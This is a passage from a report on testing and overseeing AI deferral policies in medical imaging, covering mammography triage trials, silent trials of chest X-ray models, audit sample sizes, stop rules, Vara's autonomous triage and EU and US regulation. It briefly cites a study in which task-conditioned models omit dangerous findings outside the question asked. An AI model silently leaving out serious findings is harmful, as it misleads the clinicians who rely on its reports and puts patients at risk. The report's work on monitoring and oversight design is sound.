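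Compared with standard double reading, this strategy cut workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the abstract on Cancer.fr reports that recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's target allowed. Because every exam also had a standard double reading, the trial could test the AI's clearances without any woman having to depend on them.

### Telling radiologists when to rely on the AI

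A model can also report its uncertainty to a radiologist who reads every case. At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a framework with three zones. They treat positive AI results in the "rule-in" zone and negative results in the "rule-out" zone as reliable, and advise radiologists to rely on their own judgment in the "uncertain" zone.

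Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports an average sensitivity of 95% with the framework, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. A summary line on the same page gives 93% for the framework. Of the "normal" readings, 94.6% were correct with the framework, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI.

A third of normal readings were wrong without AI, so the test must have contained far more cancers than a screening program sees, and these figures can't describe ordinary screening. In the Dutch program, fewer than 3 women in 1,000 with a normal result develop an interval cancer. Specificity and AUC did not change significantly with AI. Readers may therefore have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious without getting better at telling cancers from harmless findings, or the study may have been too small to show an improvement.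 Bahl called for larger reader studies.

The result is more encouraging than that of the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians missed more disease after a model deferred. But Hall gives no separate figures for the uncertain zone, where radiologists using the framework were meant to rely on their own judgment, so it isn't clear how well they did there.

### What carries over to a VLM

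The main lesson from Leibig's study can also be applied to a VLM. A model that is less accurate than a hospital's clinicians can still take some of their cases if its score identifies which ones. The mammography models had such a score, tested on thousands of confirmed cancers. In the brain MRI study, the VLMs' stated confidence did not reliably identify which cases they could take.

The screening models also had only one task. A VLM that answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" on every film could use the same design, clearing the film if the probability of "yes" is below a lower threshold and issuing a warning if it is above an upper one. The answer to an open question such as "What does this film show?" has no single score to compare with thresholds. A report drafter that covers 57 kinds of finding, as AIRead-CXR does, would need up to 57 pairs of thresholds, each tested on enough patients with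 that finding.

MASAI's safest feature, that one reader remained when its rule removed the other, is also hard to copy because a chest X-ray usually has only one reader to begin with. Removing that reader is a much bigger step, which MASAI didn't test.

Screening programs also know roughly how much cancer to expect, because they invite women in the same age range at regular intervals. A general-purpose VLM, by contrast, might receive a film from a routine check-up and then one from intensive care. Even in screening, thresholds can need adjusting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without affecting care, the team found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

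A software update can have a similar effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian exams, the older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. This change is an improvement, but the program would have to test the new version to know that.

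Large numbers of exams make strict limits possible. *TRUST* (2026) limits the cancer rate among mammograms that AI dismisses by using an exact binomial bound, the same method used for a certified threshold. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissed exams contains a cancer, a program needs at least 2,995 dismissed exams with no cancers among them. A typical PRAIM site would collect that many in under three months, then wait about two years for any interval cancers to appear. A hospital would need as many cleared films to certify the same limit for pneumothorax.

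The hospital would also struggle to find out which films the AI had wrongly cleared. Interval cancers are found whether or not the AI called the mammogram normal, but few hospitals systematically track missed pneumonias. Later CT scans can reveal some of them, but a "normal" answer makes a CT less likely.

Suppose a VLM finds 900 of 1,000 pneumonias, and that 60% of the patients it calls abnormal get a CT scan but only 15% of those it calls normal do. The scans would confirm 540 of the pneumonias it found and 15 of those it missed, so its miss rate would appear to be 2.7% instead of 10%. To measure the true rate, the hospital would have to check a random sample of the "normal" answers.

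## Testing a deferral policy before it is used on patients

Breast screening programs could draw on two human reads of every exam, years of follow-up and large trials. A hospital that wants a VLM to clear chest X-rays has to produce most of its own evidence, and a regulator's authorization is a poor substitute for it. Researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). The hospital can test its deferral policy in five stages, and the model affects patient care only in the last.

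| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on local cases | Error rate and coverage at the chosen threshold, overall and by patient group | Whether live data arrive on time and in the same format | Any limit exceeded, overall or in one group |
| Stress tests | How the system handles bad inputs and breakdowns | How often these happen | Too many accepted answers on unusable images, or one case that reaches nobody |
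| Silent trial | Errors, deferral rate and technical failures on live cases | How clinicians react, and whether patients benefit | Any limit exceeded, or an unexplained gap from the retrospective result |
| Reader study with the real handoff screen | Whether clinicians miss more after a handoff | Rare misses, and habits that form over months | A higher miss rate on deferred cases than the policy assumes |
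| Limited launch | Actual time to a clinician's read | Rare misses and long-term outcomes | A serious miss, or urgent handoffs that overrun their time limit |

A new model version, prompt or threshold sends the hospital back to the first stage.

### What to fix in advance

A hospital should write down its limits before it sees the results, because afterward it can nearly always find some that the system meets. It should start with the intended use: which films, which patients, which questions, and what happens after an answer is accepted. "Clears normal chest X-rays" is too vague. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists have no standard definition of "normal", and that a film that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. A looser definition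 lets the model clear more films, including more that show disease.

The reference standard determines which answers count as wrong. The signed radiology report is the easiest to obtain, but it is often incomplete. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a chest X-ray study in which readers noted missed findings in 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, almost as often as for AI reports (18.5%). CT is more reliable, but only some patients have one. As a workable compromise, two radiologists can read each film without seeing the model's answer, and a third can settle disagreements. Where a CT exists, its findings can replace the radiologists' reading of the film.

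These radiologists should record every serious finding on the film. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given one task, omit dangerous findings outside that task that they would otherwise report. A model may correctly answer "No" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" on a film with an obvious lung mass, but clearing that film would still be a serious error.

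The error budget needs a separate limit for each level of severity, because a missed large pneumothorax should count for more than a missed old rib fracture. The hospital should also list the patient groups, such as intensive care patients, in which the policy must meet a limit, and state how many cases it needs from each group.

Staffing limits how many cases the model can defer, and its running cost determines the smallest share it must handle itself to be worth using. Strict error limits can leave it few cases to handle. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%. If 20% of films are abnormal, the top of the range given in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, such a model would clear 22% to 54% of all films as normal.

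The last item is the time between taking the image and a clinician reading it. The hospital should measure its current times before promising shorter ones. In England's National Health Service (NHS), only 22% to 26% of chest X-rays had a report on the same day, according to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*. A department with similar reporting times would need extra staff to read every handed-off image within an hour.

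### Retrospective and stress tests

The retrospective test runs the complete policy, including the input checks, on past cases that were not used to set the threshold. It is quick, and the hospital can search its archive for cases of rare diseases.

One common mistake is to exclude unusable films after the model has run, which understates the deferral rate. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a program that analyzed 5,373 incoming chest X-rays in Moscow. The researchers later excluded 621 of them (11.6%) for problems such as a side view or a rotated patient. Under a deferral policy, somebody still has to deal with those films, so they should count as deferrals. If a model deferred 35% of the usable films, its deferral rate across all films would be about 43%.

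For the stress tests, the hospital gives the system the blank, blurred and mismatched images and the false premises described earlier. If the system defers on all of 59 swapped images, the hospital can be 95% confident that the system would fail to defer on fewer than 5% of similar swaps.

The hospital should also cause failures in the workflow on purpose. It can switch off the server, cut a reply short or page a radiologist who has agreed not to answer, then check that each case still reaches a named clinician in time. If even one case is lost, the project should stop until someone finds the cause, since the same fault would probably lose others.

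### What silent trials have uncovered

*STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. A silent trial can measure the model's errors, how many eligible cases the system picks up, how often it fails to run and how long it takes. It can't directly show whether the system reduces workload or speeds up reports, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, because nobody acts on the output.

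The most relevant published trial tested a small VLM that drafts X-ray reports. Huang and colleagues measured the same model's effect on reporting time in a 12-hospital American system. For 11 weeks in 2024, software also searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. It screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78. According to the radiologists' reports, 33 X-rays met the criteria for a flag, and the system caught 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant one.

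Six flags in the trial led to a call to the patient's doctors but turned out not to meet the criteria, because the patient's location or earlier imaging reports had reached the electronic record late. A retrospective test would have missed this fault, because the information would already have been in the record.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital of an image classifier that used ultrasound to predict which children with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The classifier's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new ones as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction on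 the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial on new patients.

The broken model classified every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%. A hospital whose only requirement was 90% sensitivity would have passed it.

A third trial tested a policy much like deferral. The EAGLE classifier predicts from a lung tumor slide whether the cancer has an EGFR mutation, which affects the choice of treatment. Low scores count as negative and high scores as positive, and samples in between go for a rapid laboratory test. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds on 374 earlier samples and then ran EAGLE silently on 197 new ones. They expected the strictest thresholds to avoid 25%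 of the rapid tests, but those thresholds avoided 18%. The loosest thresholds avoided 43%, as expected.

At the strictest setting, EAGLE decided only about 35 cases. Even if it was right about all of them, its true error rate could be up to 8.2% by the binomial formula. The trial therefore measured coverage much better than it measured errors.

It was also too small to support firm conclusions about separate groups of patients. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues later tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients at a Boston cancer center (*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.83 overall but 0.68 in Asian patients, 63% of whom had the mutation, more than in any other group. The gap remained when the team compared groups of Asian and European patients with the same mutation rate. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only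 about 95 Asian patients, but a hospital that looked only at the overall result would miss it.

Hospitals can also use a silent trial to choose settings. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a classifier silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had ordered in Greater Manchester. They wanted to decide which of its 124 findings should move an X-ray up the queue. They also ran it on 1,282 past X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. Prioritizing 18 findings would have caught 90.8% of those cancers and moved up 10.8% of the 13,802 X-rays. With 41 findings, the figures were 97.3% and 37.9%. The team chose 32, which gave 95.9% and 21.6%. A hospital that chooses settings this way needs a further set of cases to test them on.

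### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

None of the three figures that vendors and researchers most often report should decide whether a policy passes.

In the trial by Huang and colleagues, the flagging system made 63 errors on 97,651 films (nine misses and 54 unneeded flags), for an overall accuracy of 99.94%. A program that never flagged anything would have made only 33 errors and scored 99.97%, but it would have missed every patient who should have been flagged.

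Coverage can change even when AUROC is stable. EAGLE's AUROC was 0.896 on the samples used to set its thresholds and 0.890 in the silent trial, but the share of tests avoided at the strictest setting fell by more than a quarter.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful coverage either. On the CT, MRI and X-ray questions Khanmohammadi and colleagues used, the score with the lowest calibration error, 3.1%, could certify 7.6% of answers at a 20% error limit. The average token likelihood, which isn't a probability of being right, certified 11.5%. All three figures help engineers compare models and find faults, but the policy should pass or fail on the limits the hospital wrote down.

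### How many cleared cases to check

A hospital needs 2,995 cleared films with no misses to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared films contain a serious finding (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05), the same number as for dismissed mammograms. It needs about 4,740 films if one miss is allowed and about 6,300 if two are. The larger samples are safer because a model that misses only 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 films, which would fail the no-miss test. The hospital has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of misses beforehand, because extending the trial after each miss would give a bad model repeated chances to pass.

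At the 22% to 54% coverage calculated above, 3,000 cleared films from different patients would require between 5,600 and 13,400 films in total.

For a rare disease, even this test can be too easy to pass. Urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes appeared on only about 1 in 3,000 films in the trial by Huang and colleagues, so the hospital also needs the separate limit on missed disease described earlier. If that limit is 5%, the hospital must test the policy on at least 59 patients with the disease, with no misses. At the trial's rate, finding 59 would take about 175,000 films, or nearly five months across all 12 of its hospitals. The trial had only 33 such patients, so although it measured a miss rate of 27%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 46%.

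It is faster to add archive cases, as Bramley and colleagues did with their 1,282 cancers. But they included only cancers where the original report had described an abnormality, so the 95.9% leaves out the cancers that radiologists had overlooked, which a second look would help most.

Imperfect labels also raise the number of films needed. If the reviewing radiologists would notice only 80% of the serious findings that the model missed, the hospital has to show an observed rate below 0.8 in 1,000, which takes about 3,740 films with no misses. The 80% is a guess, and findings that are hard for the model to detect may also be hard for the reviewers. Reviewers can also see disease that isn't there. At such a strict limit, two or three false labels can make a good model fail the test, so a separate panel should check every apparent miss.

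A larger sample can make up for missing follow-up if the reasons are unrelated to patients' health. If a tenth of patients are missing for such reasons, the hospital can start with about 3,330 to end up with about 3,000. But patients may be missing because they went to another hospital or died, and a larger sample may not fix that. If 30 of 3,000 are missing, up to 1% of the cleared films could have a missed serious finding, which is ten times the limit. Bramley and colleagues had no follow-up for their 13,802 patients and assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer. Their estimate that 99.95% of unflagged films were free of lung cancer depends on that assumption.

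Having radiologists read every cleared film during the trial is therefore better than waiting for patients to come back. Follow-up still helps catch what the radiologists miss. *AI as an intervention* recommends that a silent trial measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters, which here might be a return to hospital with a serious chest condition within 30 days.

### The reader study and the launch

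*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI system with an emergency physician who read the same X-rays without seeing its output. That design shows what each one misses, but not how the physician would read an X-ray after a handoff. Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments when clinicians knew the model had deferred, so a reader study has to use the exact screen and wording the hospital plans to use.

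Each radiologist should read some films with the handoff screen and some with no AI, in random order, so that tiredness affects both equally. The films should be ones that the policy deferred. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 13.5%, the example used earlier, the study would need about 1,300 readings of diseased films under each condition. Ten radiologists would each have to read 130 such films per condition, and more if their errors cluster on the same films. Few hospitals can manage that alone. A smaller study can rule out only a large rise, and the policy should then be based on the highest miss rate that the study couldn't exclude.

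The launch should begin in one department, during the daytime, with a radiologist still reading every cleared film later the same day. The hospital can measure how quickly clinicians respond only in live use. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to a report on critical chest X-rays fell from 563 to 19 minutes when AI sorted the queue and drafted the reports, and the median time spent writing a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Some of the drop in writing time came from less typing, but radiologists may also have checked the drafts less carefully, so the hospital has to track errors as well as speed. It should decide separately whether to end the radiologist's later read, and only after checking enough cleared films.

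### Reporting standards

No single reporting checklist covers all five stages. STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the retrospective test, and CLAIM applies to imaging AI in general. TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in health care, including the prompts and how people judged the output. DECIDE-AI is for the first small-scale use in live care and includes items on user errors, safety problems and how the tool fits into clinicians' work. CONSORT-AI applies if the hospital goes on to run a randomized trial.

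Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A review led by researchers there found that some trials used measures with no clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Artificial intelligence in context* introduces CANAIRI, an international group that is working on guidance. Meanwhile, researchers borrow from other fields. Huang and colleagues followed two checklists, CLAIM and STROBE, the second of which is for observational studies. These checklists cover what to publish, so the hospital still has to set the pass marks.

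### A worked acceptance decision

Suppose a VLM has passed its retrospective and stress tests at a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day. The VLM clears films it rates as very unlikely to show anything that needs follow-up, and one radiologist reads the rest. A 60-day silent trial covers 12,000 films, each from a different patient to keep the arithmetic simple. Two radiologists check all 6,480 films that the VLM would have cleared. The upper limits in the table have 95% confidence, and all the figures are invented.

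| Criterion | Highest allowed | Result | Upper limit | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared films with a missed serious finding | 1 in 1,000 | 2 of 6,480 | 0.97 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Cleared films with any missed finding that needs follow-up | 2% | 78 of 6,480 (1.2%) | 1.5% | Yes |
| The same, emergency department | 3% | 29 of 3,600 (0.8%) | 1.1% | Yes |
| The same, wards | 3% | 23 of 2,300 (1.0%) | 1.4% | Yes |
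| The same, intensive care | 3% | 26 of 580 (4.5%) | 6.2% | **No** |
| Deferral rate | 40% | 5,520 of 12,000 (46%) | – | **No** |
| Average time to a radiologist's read (projected) | 30 minutes | 2 hours | – | **No** |

The system does well overall, with no missed finding in 98.8% of cleared films. But intensive care accounts for 9% of the cleared films and a third of the errors, including both serious misses. The projected reading time fails because the system defers 46% of films. The radiologist would receive 11.5 films an hour and could read 12, so the simple queueing model used earlier gives an average of two hours.

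Sending all intensive care films to the radiologist would remove both serious misses, but it would also add 580 reads and raise the deferral rate to 51%. The radiologist would then receive 102 films a day and could read only 96. To bring the deferral rate back to 40%, the model would have to clear 69% of the films from the other two departments instead of 57%, and it would be less sure about the extra films.

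The hospital therefore doesn't go ahead. It removes intensive care from the intended use and plans for a second radiologist to share the queue, which would cut the projected average to about seven minutes. It also sets a new deferral limit of 55%, above which the saving would no longer justify the cost.

Because the hospital made these changes after seeing the results, it has to repeat the silent trial on new films. The emergency department and the wards produce about 98 cleared films a day, so the repeat would take a month if no cleared film has a serious finding, and about nine weeks if the hospital wants to allow for two that do. The reader study starts only if the repeat meets every limit.

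## Who oversees the policy and when it is switched off

A deferral policy that passes all its tests can still fail a year later, after a scanner upgrade, a change in the patient population or a software update. Before launch, a hospital therefore has to decide who will monitor the policy and which results will make them switch it off.

### What to settle before launch

One named clinician, such as the lead chest radiologist, should be responsible for the threshold and for errors among accepted cases. Any change to the threshold should need that clinician's signature and a second from someone who doesn't manage the reading backlog, because loosening the threshold is the quickest way to shorten the backlog. The vendor shouldn't be able to change the model, the prompt or the threshold remotely without both signatures.

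Someone who had no part in choosing the system should review its errors. The reviewer has to work out whether the model misread a good image, the input checks accepted a bad one, or the handoff to the clinician failed, because each problem needs a different fix.

Switching the policy off should be easier than switching it on. Any radiologist on duty should be able to return all cases to clinicians at once, but both the owner and the reviewer should have to approve a restart.

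The table gives possible stop rules, with invented limits, for the hospital in the last worked example. With intensive care excluded, the hospital's model receives about 172 films a day and clears about 98 of them.

| Signal | Expected | All cases return to clinicians if |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate over a week | 43% | It falls below 37% or rises above 49% |
| Missed findings in a monthly audit of 300 cleared films | 2 or 3 | There are 8 or more |
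| Serious missed finding, from any source | None | There is one, until the reviewer knows the cause |
| Urgent handoffs that overrun their time limit | None | There are two in a week |
| Model version, prompt or scanner software | No change | Anything changes without approval |

A stop rule is useful only if the hospital can cope with the model off. Radiologists would then have to read all 200 of the hospital's daily films. Two radiologists can read 192 in a shift, so even with the second radiologist the hospital planned to add, the department would fall eight films further behind each day. The department needs to arrange extra cover before launch, or the owner will be under pressure to leave a failing model running.

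### Why the deferred cases can't reveal the accepted errors

Radiologists read every deferred film, so the hospital can easily compare the model's withheld answers with theirs. Those comparisons don't measure the model's accuracy on the films that nobody read, and the agreement they show can improve as the policy gets worse. Suppose a software update makes the model more confident, so that 100 difficult films in every 1,000 move from the deferred group to the accepted one, and the model is wrong about 40 of them.

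| Per 1,000 films | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 500 | 400 |
| Withheld answers that were wrong | 100 (20%) | 60 (15%) |
| Accepted | 500 | 600 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 5 (1%) | 45 (7.5%) |

A hospital that checked only the deferred films would see fewer handoffs and a more accurate model, even though the number of wrong answers reaching patients had risen ninefold.

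The remedy is for radiologists to read a random sample of the accepted cases. The hospital in the example could pick ten of its 98 cleared films each day and mix them into the ordinary worklist, so the radiologist doesn't know that the model called them normal. Reading them would take about 50 minutes a day and produce 300 audited films a month.

In the silent trial, the model missed a finding that needed follow-up in about 0.9% of cleared films from the two remaining departments. If that rate holds, the limit of eight will cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in 100. A rise to 5% would trigger the limit in about 98% of months, but a rise to 3% would trigger it in only about two months out of three.

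Rare errors are much harder to audit. At ten films a day, the hospital would need ten months to collect the 2,995 error-free films required to put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. This is another reason for a radiologist to keep reading every cleared film for some time after launch.

The hospital can get more from the same effort by sampling the riskiest films more heavily. For example, it could audit five of the 20 cleared films closest to the threshold and five of the other 78. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each error in the first group as 20/5, or 4, and each error in the second as 78/5, or 15.6. But a single error among the confident answers can change the estimate a lot.

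### Signals that arrive sooner

The deferral rate is available the same day. With 172 films a day, the daily rate could vary by chance from about 35% to 50%, but the weekly rate should stay between about 40% and 46%. A fall deserves as much attention as a rise, because an overconfident model hands off fewer cases.

The distribution of confidence scores can also shift before anyone has labelled a new case. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of scores in each band b with the share in the calibration set:

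drift = Σ (new_b − old_b) × ln(new_b ÷ old_b)

In the earlier set of 600 labelled films, each of six score bands held a sixth of the films. If the top band grew to 30% and the others shrank to 14% each, the index would be about 0.10. Banks use the index for credit scores and often investigate at around that level. The index shows that scores have moved, but the hospital still has to label cases to learn whether errors have risen.

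The override rate, the share of displayed answers that clinicians change, is as ambiguous as the sign-off rate discussed earlier. The hospital should count only edits that alter a finding. Films that nobody reads produce no overrides.

Outcomes such as a later CT or a return to hospital can reveal misses that the auditors also overlooked. But these outcomes become known weeks or years later and undercount misses, as in the earlier pneumonia example, so they can't replace the audit.

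### Updates and logs

A new model version produces different scores, so the old certificate no longer applies and the hospital should certify the threshold again. This takes less work than the first time if the hospital has kept its calibration films and the radiologists' findings, because it can run the new version on the films overnight and check the answers against the findings. It should replace some of the films regularly, since old ones won't represent images from a new scanner.

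When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor sometimes changes it without much notice. To detect this, the hospital can run the same 100 stored films every night and compare the model's probabilities with the previous night's. Because the films are the same, a clear shift means that something in the software has changed.

A log lets the hospital find the patients affected by a fault. MedLog, a proposed standard for recording each use of a clinical AI system, includes fields for the model, user, inputs, outputs and eventual outcome. For a deferral policy, the record should also include the score, the threshold in force and when a clinician accepted the case. If an audit uncovered a fault a month after it began, the hospital in the example would have to reread about 2,940 cleared films, which would take one radiologist 31 shifts, and without a log of model versions it wouldn't know which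 films to start with.

### Vara's autonomous triage

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara, whose software the PRAIM study examined, obtained a European CE certificate for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara says this is the first such certificate for screening mammograms. Its software already had a CE mark as an independent second reader, a role that Vara says PRAIM made possible.

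Vara's CE certificate places its breast screening AI in Class IIb of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers organized screening but not women with symptoms, and that every exam the AI doesn't clear still goes to at least one radiologist. Each screening program decides, under national guidelines, whether to use the software, and Vara doesn't expect immediate adoption.

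Vara credits the certificate largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. The company says ATMON sets an operating point for each site, which fixes the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. It then tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the system can automatically stop autonomous triage at that site and return every exam to radiologists, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*.

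This design is sensible and addresses the main causes of distribution shift, but the cancer detection rate would reveal a problem slowly. A typical PRAIM site screened about 1,900 women a month and found about 13 cancers. If the AI began to clear a fifth of those cancers as normal, the site would need about 11 months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The recall rate wouldn't help much, because missing those cancers would lower it by only about 4%. ATMON's daily signals may give an earlier warning, depending on what they measure.

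A random audit wouldn't solve this problem either. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 exams tagged normal, so auditors would have to reread about 7,700 cleared exams for each cancer they caught. The most direct evidence would come from interval cancers, which can appear up to two years later.

For much of the rest, there is only Vara's word. Chief executive Jonas Muff's post announcing the certificate doesn't give ATMON's limits, the share of exams that the AI will clear, the AI's expected miss rate or an example of ATMON returning a site to full reading. The Next Web notes that Vara has not named the notified body, the organization that assessed the device, and that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading rather than unread exams. Vara has also given inconsistent figures for its own reach, from over 150,000 to over 250,000 screenings a month. The notified body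 presumably saw more than the public has, so the certificate may still be sound, but a screening program should ask for the missing figures before it signs up.

It should also plan for when ATMON switches a site back. In PRAIM, exams tagged normal took about 46% of reading time in the AI group. A program that stopped reading those exams and cut its radiologists' hours to match would suddenly need 85% more reading time.

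### The law in December 2026

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

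None of this binds medical devices yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for AI in such products to August 2, 2028. A model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A major update may therefore bring new legal duties as well as require a new threshold. Muff's post presents human oversight as a current requirement of the Act, but The Next Web points out that Vara is acting before the requirement applies.

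Article 14 doesn't expressly require a person to look at every case. It requires oversight proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, and mandates checks by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A monitoring system with a stop button might therefore be enough. But the overseers must be able to reject the output "in any particular situation", and they can't do that for a mammogram that nobody has opened. Regulators or courts will have to decide how far monitoring can replace having a person read each case.

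The duty on automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on manufacturers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Explicit warnings failed in the chest X-ray research described earlier, which supports that concern.

These rules may change again. Lawmakers kept medical devices in the Act's core regime, so its requirements will apply to them directly, according to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. The campaign group Health Action International opposed moving devices out in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), because patients' protection would then depend on later rules with no guaranteed date. But the Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties it can limit where device law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal would make device law the primary framework,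 according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament will vote on the device-law revision in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), although an earlier progress report from the Council of the EU (2026) had expected a vote in early 2027.

In the United States, a VLM that interprets a scan for a clinician is a medical device. The FDA exempts some decision-support software, but only if it doesn't analyze medical images, according to the guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). In one of the guidance's examples, which is close to report drafting, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. The FDA still oversees the software if it also analyzes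 the image to produce the findings. The guidance is final, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms, but it is not legally binding.

In its guidance, the FDA also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The agency will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation, according to National Law Review. That test matters for text-only tools, since software that analyzes images doesn't qualify for the exemption anyway.

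US law allows a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists planned changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The hospital still has to recertify its own threshold, because the plan doesn't cover local patients and scanners. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for views on how to regulate generative AI devices. US law doesn't require a clinician to read every case. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them.

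In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a hospital to ensure that each X-ray exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. A hospital that wanted software alone to provide this evaluation would first have to check with its inspectors whether that is lawful. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, an undated briefing from the body that assesses treatments and technology for the NHS, describes how AI could remove low-risk mammograms from the images that people review, but doesn't authorize this use.

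Liability is clearest for manufacturers in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. But a model with a certified error limit of 5% will make some mistakes even when it works as promised, and it isn't obvious that each one is a defect. The directive leaves open how a hospital that chose the threshold, or a radiologist who signed a draft, should share liability. The hospital's contract with the vendor should state who pays for which failures, and the hospital should check that its insurance covers cases that no clinician has read.

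### Whether any case may go unread

Supporters of leaving some cases unread by a clinician point first to the shortage of radiologists. NICE's briefing describes a shortage of qualified readers in NHS breast screening. Vara estimates that about 97% of the mammograms that screening programs read twice are normal. Supporters argue that time spent on clearly normal films delays the reading of difficult ones.

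They can also argue that a human read is worth less than it seems. Readers tire over a long session, and a "normal" tag may make them look less carefully, so keeping a person in the process can reassure people without protecting patients much. In PRAIM, nearly all the recalls that radiologists made despite a normal tag were false alarms.

The 20 who did have cancer are the strongest argument on the other side, because even a tiny error rate adds up at the scale of screening. If Vara's software tagged exams as it did in PRAIM, and radiologists stopped reading those tagged normal, they would miss about 11 cancers a month at 150,000 monthly screenings and 18 at 250,000. Those numbers would be lower if Vara uses a stricter setting for autonomous triage, as it may. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake at every site, whereas two radiologists rarely have identical blind spots.

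Patients also have a say, and Verboom noted that most women would not want a mammogram that no clinician has read. If no clinician reads the exam, none can explain to the patient what they saw. The person who owns the threshold can answer for the policy but never looked at the image.

The weight given to the radiologist shortage should depend on how the hospital would use the time saved by leaving exams unread. If radiologists spent it on uncertain cases, they might find more additional cancers there than were missed among the unread exams. PRAIM's estimate for skipping every exam tagged normal suggests this. If the hospital used the time only to cut staff, patients would face the added risk without that benefit.

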